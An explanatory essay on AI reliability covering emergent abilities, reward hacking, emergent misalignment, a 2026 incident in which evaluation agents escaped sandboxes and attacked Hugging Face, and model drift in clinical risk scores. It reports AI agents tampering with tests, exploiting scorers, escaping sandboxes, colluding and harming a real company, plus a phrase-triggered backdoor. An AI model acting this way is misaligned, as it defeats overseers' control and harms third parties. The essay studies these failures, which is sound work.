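The number of wrong digits falls steadily from model A to model F, but a researcher who counts only perfect answers sees almost no improvement from A to C and then a sudden jump. A small test makes the jump look even sharper, because models A and B would each most likely score zero on 100 questions. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that real mistakes are not independent, but they found that the formula reproduces the shape of the published curves.

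"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" used arithmetic problems to test whether apparent jumps in the ability of GPT-3 models came from the way their answers were scored. Counting the wrong tokens in the same answers, instead of counting only perfect answers, turned the jump into a smooth improvement. Keeping the strict score but adding many more questions showed that even the smallest models did better than chance. In BIG-Bench, a public collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under just two scores, neither of which gives credit for a near miss. The paper also produced "emergent" abilities in image models, where nobody had reported any, by using a harsh enough score.

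Wei and colleagues had partly anticipated this. They warned that requiring an exact match could hide gradual progress, and on six BIG-Bench tasks they found the loss improving in small models whose scores were still near chance. But they could not tell from the loss at what size the score would jump. Schaeffer and colleagues did not claim that language models cannot have emergent abilities, and they could not run their tests on several of the disputed models because the developers had kept them private.

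For a risk assessment, the strict score is often the relevant one. If an attack on a computer network needs ten successful steps, a model that manages nine of them has not broken in. Harm can therefore rise suddenly even when the underlying skill grows smoothly. *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) reports a related problem with the smoother measure. On a word-unscrambling task, the number of wrong tokens correlated poorly with exact matches, so even a good forecast of wrong tokens would be little help in predicting exact matches.

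### The dispute since 2024

Later experiments found jumps in performance that remain even with continuous measures. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) followed models through training and tested them on MMLU and a similar Chinese exam. It scored them on accuracy and on two continuous measures, one of which was the probability that the model gave to the correct choice. All three measures stayed flat until the loss fell below a certain level and then began to improve. The paper proposed defining an emergent ability by loss instead of model size.

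Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, offer an explanation that draws on both sides. Most studies train only one model of each size because training is expensive. Zhao and colleagues trained small models from hundreds of random seeds at each size, on addition problems of up to 35 digits, and tested them on 40 digits. At many sizes the models fell into two groups, one that could handle the longer problems and one that mostly failed. The share of successful runs rose gradually with model size. A researcher who trained only one model per size could see a sudden jump when a run happened to fall into the successful group.

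The two groups remained when the team replaced accuracy with a continuous measure based on loss, so scoring by accuracy had not created them. There was still a real threshold, but it came at a lower depth than one would infer from a single run. No model succeeded below that depth, and a few succeeded just above it.

The researchers found something similar in Qwen2.5, a family of working language models from Alibaba. They made 80 copies of a version with 500 million weights, reset the last layer of each to different random values, and trained the copies further on news text mixed with some exam questions. With 10% exam questions, some copies scored near zero on MMLU and others scored at least 25%, the rate expected from guessing among four choices. A version three times as large reliably reached that level. Reaching it is a modest ability, and much of the difference between the groups was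 whether a copy had learned to answer in the multiple-choice format at all.

Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, looked for the change inside the network. Attention is how a language model draws on particular earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. The team studied models of five sizes, with ten random seeds for each. One task was to continue a repeated sequence of numbers. Some of the smallest models never learned it, while all ten models at each of the two largest sizes did, at different points in training. The probability of the right answer stayed very low and then rose sharply between one saved copy of the model and the next.

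At the same moment, parts of the attention mechanism went from spreading their weight almost evenly over the earlier text to picking out the relevant tokens. Copying these new attention patterns into the version saved just before the jump recovered most of the improvement. This is good evidence that the jump reflects a real change in the model. But the largest model had only 410 million parameters, and the tasks were very simple.

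Some researchers object to the word "ability". *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Lu and colleagues, who attribute the supposed emergent abilities to a combination of memory, knowledge of language and in-context learning, which is a model's use of examples in its input. If they are right, that would change what the jumps mean for theories of intelligence. This explanation matters less to an assessor, who needs to know what the model can do when a user supplies the examples.

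Forecasting remains unreliable in practice. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that performance on particular tasks closely followed a simple linear trend in only 39% of cases. Apparently harmless changes to an experiment could alter the trend completely. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), which reviews the dispute, concludes that well-chosen scores reduce the irregularity without eliminating it. It also reports the more hopeful finding that, if the training data stay the same, a model's loss corresponds closely to what it can do, even when its size or design changes. Schaeffer and colleagues' explanation therefore holds for many of the original examples, but not all of them.

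### How a reward can teach the wrong thing

Unwanted behaviour can also come from training that ran correctly. In reinforcement learning, a model tries a task many times, a scoring program gives each attempt a reward, and the training program adjusts the weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely. Developers have to choose a reward that a computer can calculate. Reward misspecification is the gap between that reward and what they want, and reward hacking is behaviour that exploits the gap. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes an example from a decade earlier, in which an agent in a boat-racing game learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly instead of finishing the race.

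A small calculation shows why this happens. Suppose an agent has to repair a program, and earns 1 point if the repaired program passes a set of automatic tests. An honest repair passes 30% of the time. Tampering with the tests works 90% of the time. If the agent tampers in a share *q* of its attempts, its average reward is

0.9*q* + 0.3(1 − *q*) = 0.3 + 0.6*q*

The average reward rises with *q*, so every step of training that increases the reward pushes the agent towards tampering, even if nobody designed it to cheat. If a monitor catches some of the tampering and sets its reward to zero, honest repair earns more on average only if the monitor catches more than two-thirds of it, because 0.9 × 1/3 = 0.3. If the task is impossible, honest work earns nothing, so any cheat that sometimes succeeds earns more.

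Reward hacks have become more elaborate as models have become more capable. OpenAI describes an agent that had to recreate a piece of software. The agent found a previously unknown weakness in the testing interface, used it to reach the original software and copied that into its submission. It received a high reward because the reward measured whether the submission worked like the original.

### Narrow training with broad effects

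Reward hacks concern the task a model is being trained on, but researchers have also found side effects of training far from that task. Developers often adapt a finished model by fine-tuning, which means training it further on a smaller set of examples. For *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley, Tan and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on about 6,000 examples in which a user asks for coding help and the assistant supplies code with a security flaw without mentioning it. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming, such as what it would do as ruler of the world.

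On eight questions the researchers selected, about 20% of the answers were misaligned, meaning they expressed or served aims hostile to people. Some said that AI should enslave humans, and others gave dangerous advice. The original GPT-4o gave no such answers to these questions.

Two controls make the result more convincing. A copy of the model fine-tuned on secure code gave no misaligned answers to the same questions. Another copy, fine-tuned on conversations where the user asked for insecure code to teach a security class, almost never gave misaligned answers. Insecure code alone was evidently not enough to cause the change, which seems to have depended on the assistant in the examples quietly harming the user. In a further experiment, the examples contained insecure code only when the request included a particular phrase. The resulting model gave misaligned answers mainly when that phrase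 was present, so a tester who didn't know the phrase would probably have passed the model as safe.

The researchers chose questions likely to reveal the effect, so these rates do not show how often misaligned answers occur in ordinary use. They also used GPT-4o to grade the answers, so the rates are subject to the weaknesses of model graders. The effect was weaker in an open model from the Qwen family, but the version of the work published in *Nature* in January 2026 reports misaligned answers in up to half of cases for some models.

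Other researchers have reproduced the effect without using OpenAI's models or fine-tuning on computer code. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) reports the results of fine-tuning Llama-3.3-70B, an open model from Meta, on risky financial advice. The model's rate of misaligned answers rose from 0% to 40.7%, and its score on a separate honesty test fell from 56.3% to 46.2%.

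One explanation is that fine-tuning can change more than how a model does the task it is trained on. A model trained on human text has learned to imitate many kinds of writer, including malicious ones. Fine-tuning can make it better at reproducing examples of insecure code by teaching it a narrow rule about code, or by making it write more like a malicious person in general. OpenAI's *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) supports the second possibility. It describes an internal pattern, associated with villainous characters, that became more active after this kind of fine-tuning. Artificially strengthening the pattern produced misaligned answers, and weakening it reduced them.

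The Llama experiment fits this account reasonably well. Using a technique called activation steering, the researchers added the original model's internal pattern for honesty to the fine-tuned model while it was answering. The misalignment rate fell from 40.7% to 24.2% or 20.8%, depending on the method. They concluded that fine-tuning had left the model's internal representation of honesty in place. But a good deal of the misalignment remained, so honesty cannot fully explain it.

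In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) found that the misalignment caused by narrow fine-tuning varies considerably from question to question. They could predict some of this variation from the original model's internal activity as it read each question, before any narrow fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also shifted the model's internal activity in partly similar directions on the training examples and on the unrelated questions, which helps explain how training on the examples could affect answers to the unrelated questions.

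### The Hugging Face incident

Some behaviour depends on what surrounds a model. An agent with tools can change files that it later reads. If another agent reads the same files, the first agent's output becomes the second one's input. Testing each agent alone reveals little about these interactions, and there can be many of them, since 1,200 agents form 719,400 pairs.

In July 2026, agents running inside OpenAI broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets for other developers. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skill with ExploitGym, in which each agent had to find and use a weakness in a piece of software to retrieve a hidden string of text. The agents ran in isolated virtual computers, called sandboxes, with no direct internet access. OpenAI meant each agent to work alone, but the sandboxes all shared an internal service for installing software packages.

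METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reconstructs what followed. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models, worked with a researcher from Redwood Research, a similar organisation. OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents. Many of them began looking for ways to cheat, mostly agents whose tasks were unintentionally impossible. On 8 July one agent used the shared service to leave a request for help where other agents could find it. Within a few hours more than 50 agents were using this improvised message board. By 13 July about 1,200 agents had posted over 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had taken part in the attack.

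Very rare behaviour can matter when many agents are running. If only one agent in 10,000 would ever leave a particular kind of message for others, the chance that at least one of 20,000 independent agents does so is 1 − 0.9999^20,000, or about 86%. Once other agents respond to the message, their behaviour is no longer independent. A test of a few hundred separate agents could easily produce no such message, and would not show how hundreds of agents behave after reading one.

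The attack on Hugging Face was also pointless. According to a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026), *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, the agents had found a universal way to cheat within four hours. But some had read the public description of ExploitGym and assumed in their written reasoning that the scoring program would also check how they had obtained each answer, so they began large joint projects to deceive it. METR concludes that the attack grew out of this work and seems to have been mainly a search for information about the scorer. OpenAI puts more emphasis on agents looking for solutions online. OpenAI's version of the scorer did not check the method, so the agents could have submitted the answers they already had.

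Agents sometimes set aside their own objections because of messages from other agents. In one case, an agent noted in its reasoning that it should not do unauthorised harm to a real company's systems. Another agent then posted "GO" with a six-minute deadline, and the first treated this as authorisation and continued. Other agents refused to take part, and a few tried to stop the transfer of private data.

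Some of this behaviour began as a side effect of training. OpenAI found that attempts to probe the limits of the test environment became more common during a training run that contributed to the model mainly responsible, and that rewards then reinforced these attempts. Unauthorised communication also increased. OpenAI believes this began when agents generalised from exercises in which they were supposed to cooperate. The shared service allowed these tendencies to combine.

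Several contributing failures were quite ordinary. The package service could reach the internet, and it did not separate different users' activity. OpenAI already monitored the written reasoning of many of its agents for signs of misconduct, but not in these evaluations. It had also left out safeguards that it uses in its public products. In a test designed after the incident, ChatGPT's production instructions and surrounding software reduced the tendency to compromise infrastructure more than a hundredfold. OpenAI also says that the monitoring system it was using in August, after the incident, would have alerted staff more than a day before the break-in. METR's investigation did not set out to confirm OpenAI's claims.

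Some of the agents' behaviour was harder to foresee. They found and combined several previously unknown security flaws, which a competent review of the sandbox could have missed. Although OpenAI had given them no shared goal, they also divided up work, helped each other when it did nothing for their own tasks, and in some cases risked their own results to gather information for the group.

The public record has limits. METR's team spent six days at OpenAI and relied heavily on AI agents to read more than a thousand very long transcripts, though it describes these agents as often unreliable. OpenAI set the period under investigation and could remove confidential information, but METR reports that, except where noted, OpenAI removed nothing important to its conclusions. METR's remit did not cover the earlier events in training, so the account of how the behaviour began comes from OpenAI alone.

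### Who could have predicted what

A developer is in the best position to predict new abilities, because it has the saved copies of a model, the loss at each stage and the probabilities behind each answer. In the example of ten-digit addition, someone who knew how many digits models A, B and C got right could have made a fair guess about model F, but an outsider who knew only how often they got the whole answer right could not. Developers usually train a large model only once, though, so they can't see whether another seed would have produced a different result. Wei and colleagues suggested a cruder forecast that anyone can make, which is that new abilities are most likely to appear in tasks that current models fail. This gives an assessor a list of abilities to watch for, but doesn't predict when they will appear.

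Anyone who knew about the boat race could have predicted that agents would exploit a badly chosen reward, even if they could not have predicted how. Emergent misalignment, however, was unexpected to the people who discovered it. Now that it is known, a company can check for it by asking a model questions unrelated to the fine-tuning, both before and after. Detecting the early signs that Zhang and colleagues found requires access to the model's internal activity, which customers using a model over the internet normally don't have.

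The Hugging Face attack surprised even specialists, including one of its investigators, who wrote an essay called *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. Established methods of risk assessment would have struggled as well. Jackson, Raman and colleagues (2026) point out in *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* that these methods, developed for nuclear plants and aircraft, assume that engineers can broadly identify in advance the ways a system may fail. Hardly anyone would have included a joint research project to deceive a scoring program among those possible failures.

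OpenAI could not have known which company its agents would attack, but about six weeks before the agents did serious damage, some of its staff had evidence that they could get out of their sandboxes. An agent left its first note for other agents on 12 May, and by late May a team at OpenAI had noticed both the messages and unauthorised access to the internet. The leaders who handled an outage of the package service in early July did not understand the significance of the messages. Their staff rebuilt the service, which happened to erase the message board, and the evaluations resumed. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes several such warnings that the company missed or failed to act on.

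## Why does performance change when the model has not?

OpenAI's agents caused harm by behaving in ways that nobody had tested. A model can also start to fail while behaving exactly as it did in testing, because the cases it receives have changed.

### Accuracy belongs to a model and its data together

Write x for an input, such as a letter, y for the right answer, such as "waive the fee", and f for the trained model. The model's error rate is

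error rate = sum of P(x, y) over all pairs where f(x) ≠ y

Here P(x, y), the joint distribution, is how often each combination of letter and right answer turns up. Freezing the weights fixes f. After that, the true error rate can change only if P(x, y) changes, so a claim that a model is 94% accurate is incomplete until it names the data. The joint distribution splits into two factors:

P(x, y) = P(y | x) P(x)

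P(x) is how common each input is, and P(y | x) is how likely each answer is once you know the input.

In covariate shift, the inputs change, so P(x) changes but P(y | x) stays the same. Suppose the library starts lending laptops, and its waiver model is right about 95% of letters on books but only 70% of letters on laptops. When laptops come to account for a fifth of the letters, the model's overall accuracy falls to 0.8 × 95% + 0.2 × 70% = 90%, even though it is as accurate as before on each kind of letter. If the new letters were easier than the old ones, its overall accuracy would rise.

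Concept drift is a change in P(y | x). If the library decides that a hospital stay no longer excuses a late return, the letters look the same as before, but many of them now have a different right answer. The model will keep granting waivers under the old policy.

The distribution can also be split as P(x | y) P(y). In label shift, P(y) changes, meaning some outcomes become more or less common, while P(x | y) stays the same. For example, people with flu have much the same symptoms in January and July, but far fewer people have flu in July. A fever in July is therefore less likely to mean flu, so P(y | x) changes too and the definitions overlap. The distinction matters mainly for fixing the model. If only P(y) has changed, developers can correct the model's scores with a simple formula. Other changes in P(y | x) usually require new examples with correct answers.

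### One detector at two rates of illness

Suppose a detector has a sensitivity of 80%, meaning that it raises an alarm for 80% of people who have an illness, and a specificity of 90%, meaning that it stays silent for 90% of people who don't. If a share *p* of patients have the illness, the share of alarms that are right (the positive predictive value) is

0.8*p* / (0.8*p* + 0.1(1 − *p*))

| Per 1,000 patients | 10% are ill | 2% are ill |
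|---|---|---|
| People with the illness | 100 | 20 |
| Correct alarms | 80 | 16 |
| False alarms | 90 | 98 |
| Share of alarms that are right | 47% | 14% |
| Share of all patients classified correctly | 89% | 90% |

The detector is the same in both columns. When the illness becomes rarer, correct alarms fall by four-fifths, but false alarms stay about the same because the large number of healthy people barely changes. Overall accuracy rises slightly, so a manager who watched only that figure would see no problem, while nurses would find that six out of seven alarms were false.

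### A risk score for American veterans

Something similar happened at the US Veterans Health Administration (VA), whose Care Assessment Needs algorithm estimates each patient's chance of going into hospital or dying within 90 days. Developers trained it on records from 2016, and the VA began using it in January 2019. *Performance Drift in a Nationally Deployed Population Health Risk Algorithm* (Kolla, Linn and colleagues, 2025) applied the original formula to 27.8 million yearly records from 7.2 million veterans.

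Several VA programmes treat veterans with scores in the top tenth as high-risk. The share of that group who were hospitalised or died fell from 18.3% for the 2016 scores to 14.3% for the 2020 scores, which meant an estimated 18,000 more false positives. The VA also tracks how many high-risk veterans receive palliative care, and that measure becomes less meaningful as more of the group turn out not to be high-risk.

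The published figures suggest that a lower rate of hospitalization and death explains nearly all of the fall in the share of flags that were right. Among all the veterans, the share who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.76% to 2.97%, mostly when the outcome period reached early 2020 and the COVID-19 pandemic. The algorithm caught about 48% of these people at both the start and the end of the study. Because it always flags a tenth of patients, the share of flags that are right should be about 0.48 × 3.76% / 10% = 18% for 2016 and 0.48 × 2.97% / 10% = 14% for 2020.

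Kolla and colleagues say that demographic, laboratory and health-care-use variables also contributed to the drift. But retraining the algorithm without the inputs that had shifted most or had the largest effects did not reduce the drift, which gives that explanation little support. They found no significant drift between the 2016 and 2018 scores, so the algorithm held up well until conditions changed sharply.

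### The Epic sepsis model

Performance can also differ between places. In 2018, Epic Systems, an American supplier of medical records software, released a model that warns of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and hundreds of hospitals adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model on 38,455 hospitalisations at the University of Michigan, 7% of which involved sepsis.

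Epic's sepsis prediction model achieved an AUROC of 0.63 among Michigan Medicine patients, compared with 0.76 to 0.83 in Epic's own documentation, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients* (2021). AUROC is the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without, so random guessing would achieve 0.5. At the hospital's alarm setting, the model caught 33% of sepsis cases, and 12% of its alarms were right. A difference in how common sepsis is cannot by itself explain the gap in AUROC, because AUROC does not depend on the proportion of patients who have sepsis.

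Part of the explanation may be that the two sides were predicting different things. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* (2021), one of the researchers said Epic's analysis was not wrong, but that Epic had defined sepsis by billing codes, which he considered imprecise. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) later tested another sepsis model on 198,494 patient encounters and found that the model's performance varied substantially among three standard definitions. In the notation above, changing the definition changes y, and therefore P(y | x), even for the same patients on the same day.

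Other hospitals obtained very different results from the same Epic model. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (2026) gives a pooled AUROC of 0.65, with a heterogeneity index of 99.7%, meaning that almost none of the variation between hospitals was due to chance. The average is therefore a poor guide to any particular hospital. *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis* (2026) cites results ranging from 0.47, slightly worse than a coin toss, to 0.83.

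In 2022 Epic released a second version, which hospitals can adjust using their own past records. *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) tested it on 227,091 encounters at four health systems that had all made this adjustment. The new version outperformed the old one at all four, with AUROCs ranging from 0.82 to 0.92. The researchers then set the alarm threshold at each site so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases.

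| Health system | Encounters with sepsis | Score that triggers an alarm | Specificity | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 4.1% | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 6.4% | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 3.5% | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 1.8% | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Sepsis was less than half as common at MetroHealth as at Michigan, yet MetroHealth's alarms were right more often. Specificity was fixed in the detector example, but here it also depended on the patients. Wong and colleagues suggest that the model is better at recognising sepsis that begins before patients arrive than sepsis that develops during a complicated hospital stay. A hospital that copied another's threshold could get very different results from the same product. For example, Michigan already misses 40% of cases, and it would miss more if it used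 Emory's threshold of 37.

### Gradual and sudden ageing

Comparisons between hospitals show that performance depends on the data, but they don't show what happens as a model gets older. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022) studied this by simulation in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*. They used 32 datasets covering weather in Basel, delays at 15 US airports, waiting times at four outpatient clinics and the prices of 11 US stocks. They trained four standard kinds of model, including linear regression and a neural network, on each dataset.

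In each simulated deployment, the researchers trained a model on one year of data and tested it on data from a later date. They divided its later error by its error at the time of training, so a value of 2 means the error doubled. They repeated this for many starting dates and time gaps.

Performance degraded in 91% of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. The article's main text sets no minimum for what counted as degradation, so this figure shows that degradation is common but not how serious it usually is. Some models got worse gradually. On the weather data, a neural network stayed accurate for about a year and then deteriorated rapidly, while a linear model trained on the same data stayed accurate for several years. Other models kept a low typical error but made a wider range of errors, which an average would not reveal.

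Vela and colleagues chose datasets without abrupt changes, and they argue that ageing is separate from drift in the data and caused by the models themselves. This is hard to accept as stated, because a frozen model's expected error cannot change unless the joint distribution of inputs and outcomes does. A smooth graph of delays or temperatures does not rule out a change in how they relate to the inputs. The results better fit the idea that some models are much more sensitive than others to shifts too subtle to notice. The paper's practical advice would still make sense. Developers can run the same simulation on their own past data and choose a model partly by how well it ages.

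Several models in use have kept most of their accuracy over time or in new settings. *Prospective validation and real-time implementation* (2026) describes a model that predicts deaths after surgery. Its AUROC fell by a statistically significant but modest amount in live use, although the patients differed somewhat from those in the training data. In the meta-analysis of Epic's tools, a model that predicts unplanned readmissions had a pooled AUROC of 0.70, close to Epic's figure of 0.73. *Service-Specific Heterogeneity in Sepsis Variable Significance and Machine Learning Model Performance* (2026) reports that machine-learning models were also more stable across a hospital's departments than scores based on fixed rules, which became less accurate in some of them.

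Most of this evidence comes from medicine, where hospitals record outcomes and researchers can obtain the records. The test on 11 stocks was a simulation and provides little evidence about the models that banks use.

### When predictions change the data

Hospitals install a warning system so that doctors will act on it, and their actions change the outcomes that researchers later use to judge the model. Suppose the detector gives its alarms before the illness develops, in a group where 10% of patients would otherwise become ill. Doctors respond to the 80 correct alarms and prevent the illness in half of those patients. The records now show 40 correct alarms out of 170, or 24%, instead of 47%. The detector appears to have become much worse because the 40 prevented cases are counted as false alarms.

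If developers retrain the model on these records, it will learn that the warning signs are less dangerous than they are without treatment. It may then give lower scores to the kind of patient the old version helped. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) makes the same point about risk models, which are built on data from when no one was acting on their predictions. *Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (2025) describes this as a change in the relationship the model learned, which makes it a form of concept drift that the model itself causes.

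A feedback loop can also make a model look better than it is. Wong and colleagues counted a patient as having sepsis only if clinicians had ordered cultures and antibiotics. An alarm may prompt a doctor to place those orders, making the records more likely to count the alarm as correct. The researchers acknowledged this risk, but recorded sepsis rates stayed in line with past rates, and all four sites had already been using alarms from the older version. Both facts make a large distortion less likely, but they don't rule out the problem.

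Some feedback loops leave gaps in the data. If the library lets its model refuse waivers automatically and most borrowers pay, no clerk reads their letters. A later training set would either include the model's refusals as if they were right answers or leave those letters out. Either way, developers could not learn from it that the model had been too strict.

### Ways to detect drift

The easiest method is to compare recent inputs with the training data, because this doesn't require knowing the right answers. Software might compare the average age of patients, the share of letters that mention a hospital, or the whole distribution of each input. A statistical test then indicates whether chance could plausibly explain the difference.

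These alarms can be false because a real change in the inputs may not affect performance. In simulations by Vela and colleagues, some models remained accurate for years despite outliers and downward drift in the patient data and strong seasonal changes in the weather. Large samples make such alarms more likely. If 10% of last year's letters mentioned a hospital and 10.5% of this year's do, the difference is about 0.4 standard errors with 1,000 letters a year, which could easily be chance. With 100,000 letters a year, it is about 3.7 standard errors and the test raises an alarm, although half a percentage point probably doesn't matter. A team that tests 100 inputs every day at the usual 5% level should also expect about five alarms a day even when nothing has changed.

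Input tests also miss changes that don't affect the inputs. If the library changes its policy on hospital stays, the letters stay the same, so no test on them will show a difference.

A second method compares the model's outputs over time. In the example above, the detector raises alarms for 17% of patients when 10% are ill, but for only 11.4% when 2% are. If its sensitivity and specificity have not changed, an analyst can even work backwards to the rate of illness:

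*p* = (alarm rate − 0.10) / 0.70 = (0.114 − 0.10) / 0.70 = 2%

The VA's algorithm shows how this can fail. It flags the top-ranked tenth of patients, so the share it flags never changes. Its underlying predictions would not have helped much either, because they averaged 3.7% for both the 2016 and 2020 scores, while the share of patients who were hospitalized or died fell from 3.8% to 3.0%.

The direct way to detect a change is to compare the model's answers with the correct ones, but the correct ones often arrive late. The VA has to wait 90 days for each outcome. A small organisation also has to wait until it has enough outcomes to compare. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall from 18% to 14% in the share of alarms that are correct, using a standard test at the 5% level, an analyst needs about 1,300 alarms with known outcomes from before the change and as many from after it. The VA flags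 over half a million patients a year, but a clinic that flags five a day would need almost nine months to collect each set.

For some predictions, the right answer never becomes known. A bank doesn't find out whether an applicant it refused would have repaid the loan, and a hospital can't tell whether a patient it treated early would otherwise have become ill. *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools* (Ansari, Baur and Admon, 2026) calls the hospital's problem "confounding medical interventions" and proposes using causal inference to address it. Causal inference methods try to estimate what would have happened without treatment, but they require assumptions that the hospital's records may not be able to confirm.

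Even when outcomes are known promptly and reliably, average accuracy can hide a serious decline in one group. If accuracy falls from 90% to 60% for a group that makes up 5% of patients, overall accuracy falls by only 1.5 percentage points. *TRIAGE* (2026), which proposes standards for evaluating clinical AI, recommends monitoring subgroups separately for this reason. But each subgroup provides fewer outcomes, so the clinic in the example would have to wait even longer to collect enough of them.

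### What organisations monitor in practice

*Monitoring Machine Learning Systems in Production* (Naveed, Pasquini and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 94 sources on monitoring models in use, 37 of them academic. Shifts in inputs and outputs were among the most commonly monitored properties. Only two sources monitored concept drift, the fewest for any property. Fifteen mentioned that the correct answers needed to check predictions may arrive late, never arrive, or become unobservable because someone acted on a prediction. Eight suggested workarounds, such as substitute signals.

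These numbers count publications, 39 of which are websites for monitoring tools, so they show what vendors and researchers describe better than what most companies do. The low count for concept drift may also overstate how much it is neglected, since many more sources describe monitoring predictive performance against actual outcomes, which can reveal concept drift even if the source doesn't use the term. The pattern still makes sense, because organisations tend to monitor what they can measure immediately, and concept drift, the change most likely to make a model's answers wrong, is among the hardest to detect without new labels.

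There is little proof that the available tools work. Of the 78 sources that presented a tool or method, 45 reported no formal evaluation, 24 tested it offline or under controlled conditions, and nine evaluated it in live use. Vendors often cite the number of customers or predictions they handle, but these figures measure how much a product is used, not whether it catches failures.

The evidence is weakest for language models and other generative AI, where most sources come from vendors. These systems can drift. A chatbot trained on data from before the library raised its late fee may keep quoting the old one, and people may start asking it about subjects its developers never tested. A provider may also replace the model behind the chatbot, but that is a separate cause of change. The review covers monitoring methods and does not measure how much language models' performance changes in use.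 Many of the tools use a second language model to grade the first one's answers, so they share the weaknesses of model graders. If the grader's training data are also out of date, it may accept the old fee as correct.

Naveed and colleagues found that software now handles much of the work of detecting changes and sending alerts, but people still do most of the work of finding the cause. The most frequently reported difficulty, in 31 sources, was working out which part of a system was responsible. Accuracy might fall because patients' health has changed, or because a laboratory has started reporting results in different units. In the second case, retraining the model would be the wrong response.

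When the world really has changed, the obvious remedy is to retrain the model on recent data, but developers have to decide how far back the data should go. Old records may describe conditions that no longer exist, and a short recent period may leave out something important. When Vela and colleagues trained a neural network on three months of weather data instead of a full year, its errors varied more with the seasons and peaked higher. Automatic retraining also needs a steady supply of correct answers and can introduce new errors. Vela and colleagues write that many high-risk industries, such as health care, have preferred to avoid it for these reasons.

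## Why can an update or a repair break something else?

Retraining can introduce new errors because the same weights produce a model's right and wrong answers. The library's programmer could correct the late fee for 65-year-olds without changing it for anyone else, but trained models rarely have a weight that affects only one group of borrowers.

### Repairing the waiver model

Suppose a simple waiver model has one weight for each word. It adds up the weights of the words in a letter, turns the sum *s* into a score of 1 / (1 + e^(−*s*)), and waives the fee if the score exceeds 0.8. "Forgot" has a weight of −2 because clerks rarely excused forgetfulness. "Moving" has a weight of 2, and "hospice" has a weight of 0 because it never appeared in the old letters.

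A man writes that he forgot his book while he was in a hospice, and the model rejects his letter. Developers then train the model on the letter until its score passes 0.8, which requires the word weights to sum to about 1.4. Because the loss depends only on that sum, training raises the weights for "forgot" and "hospice" equally, by 1.7 each.

| Words in the letter | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|
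| forgot, hospice | 0.12 | 0.80 |
| forgot | 0.12 | 0.43 |
| forgot, moving | 0.50 | 0.85 |

The repair works, but the model now also waives the fee for people who forgot a book while moving house, which the clerks had always refused to do.

Developers can limit this damage by retraining on the new letter together with the 20,000 old ones. The old letters include many refusals for forgetfulness, which keep the weight for "forgot" near −2, so most of the correction goes to "hospice". This works well in this model because each word has its own weight. A large language model uses many of the same weights for a hospice letter, a tax question and a poem, and developers can protect only the behaviour they remember to include in the training data. The hostile answers that GPT-4o gave after fine-tuning on insecure code are an extreme example of what they may miss.

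### Changing anything changes everything

Sculley, Holt and colleagues (2015) called this problem entanglement in *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems*. They summed up their experience at Google as "Changing Anything Changes Everything", a principle that covers a model's inputs, its training settings and the choice of training data. They did not measure the effect, and the slogan overstates it, since many changes are too small to matter. But developers usually can't tell from the change itself which answers it will affect.

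Even correcting an error in the data can cause problems. Suppose a hospital's thermometers read half a degree too high, and a model trained on their readings has learned to raise an alarm at 38.5°C. When a patient's temperature is 38.2°C, the thermometer shows 38.7°C and the model raises the alarm. If the hospital repairs the thermometers, the same patient's reading is 38.2°C and the model doesn't raise the alarm.

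Sculley and colleagues also warn that improving one model can make the majority vote of a group of models less accurate. Suppose three models each get 10 cases in 100 wrong, and no two fail on the same case. The majority is then always right. If developers reduce one model's errors to eight, but a second model also gets those eight cases wrong, the majority is wrong on all eight.

### Better on average and worse for some

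Researchers use the term "negative flip" for a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, and "positive flip" for the reverse. The change in accuracy is the share of positive flips minus the share of negative ones, so average accuracy can be good even when there are many of both. Suppose the library retrains its waiver model and compares the two versions on 10,000 letters.

| | New model right | New model wrong | Total |
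|---|---|---|---|
| Old model right | 8,600 | 400 | 9,000 |
| Old model wrong | 700 | 300 | 1,000 |
| Total | 9,300 | 700 | 10,000 |

Accuracy rises from 90% to 93%, but 400 letters that used to get a right answer now get a wrong one. More than half of the new model's errors are ones the old model did not make. If an advice centre sends the library 50 such letters a month, and the flips are spread evenly, the centre has an 87% chance (1 − 0.96^50) of getting at least one new error in the first month. The two accuracy figures alone don't show this, because they are compatible with any number of negative flips from 0 to 700.

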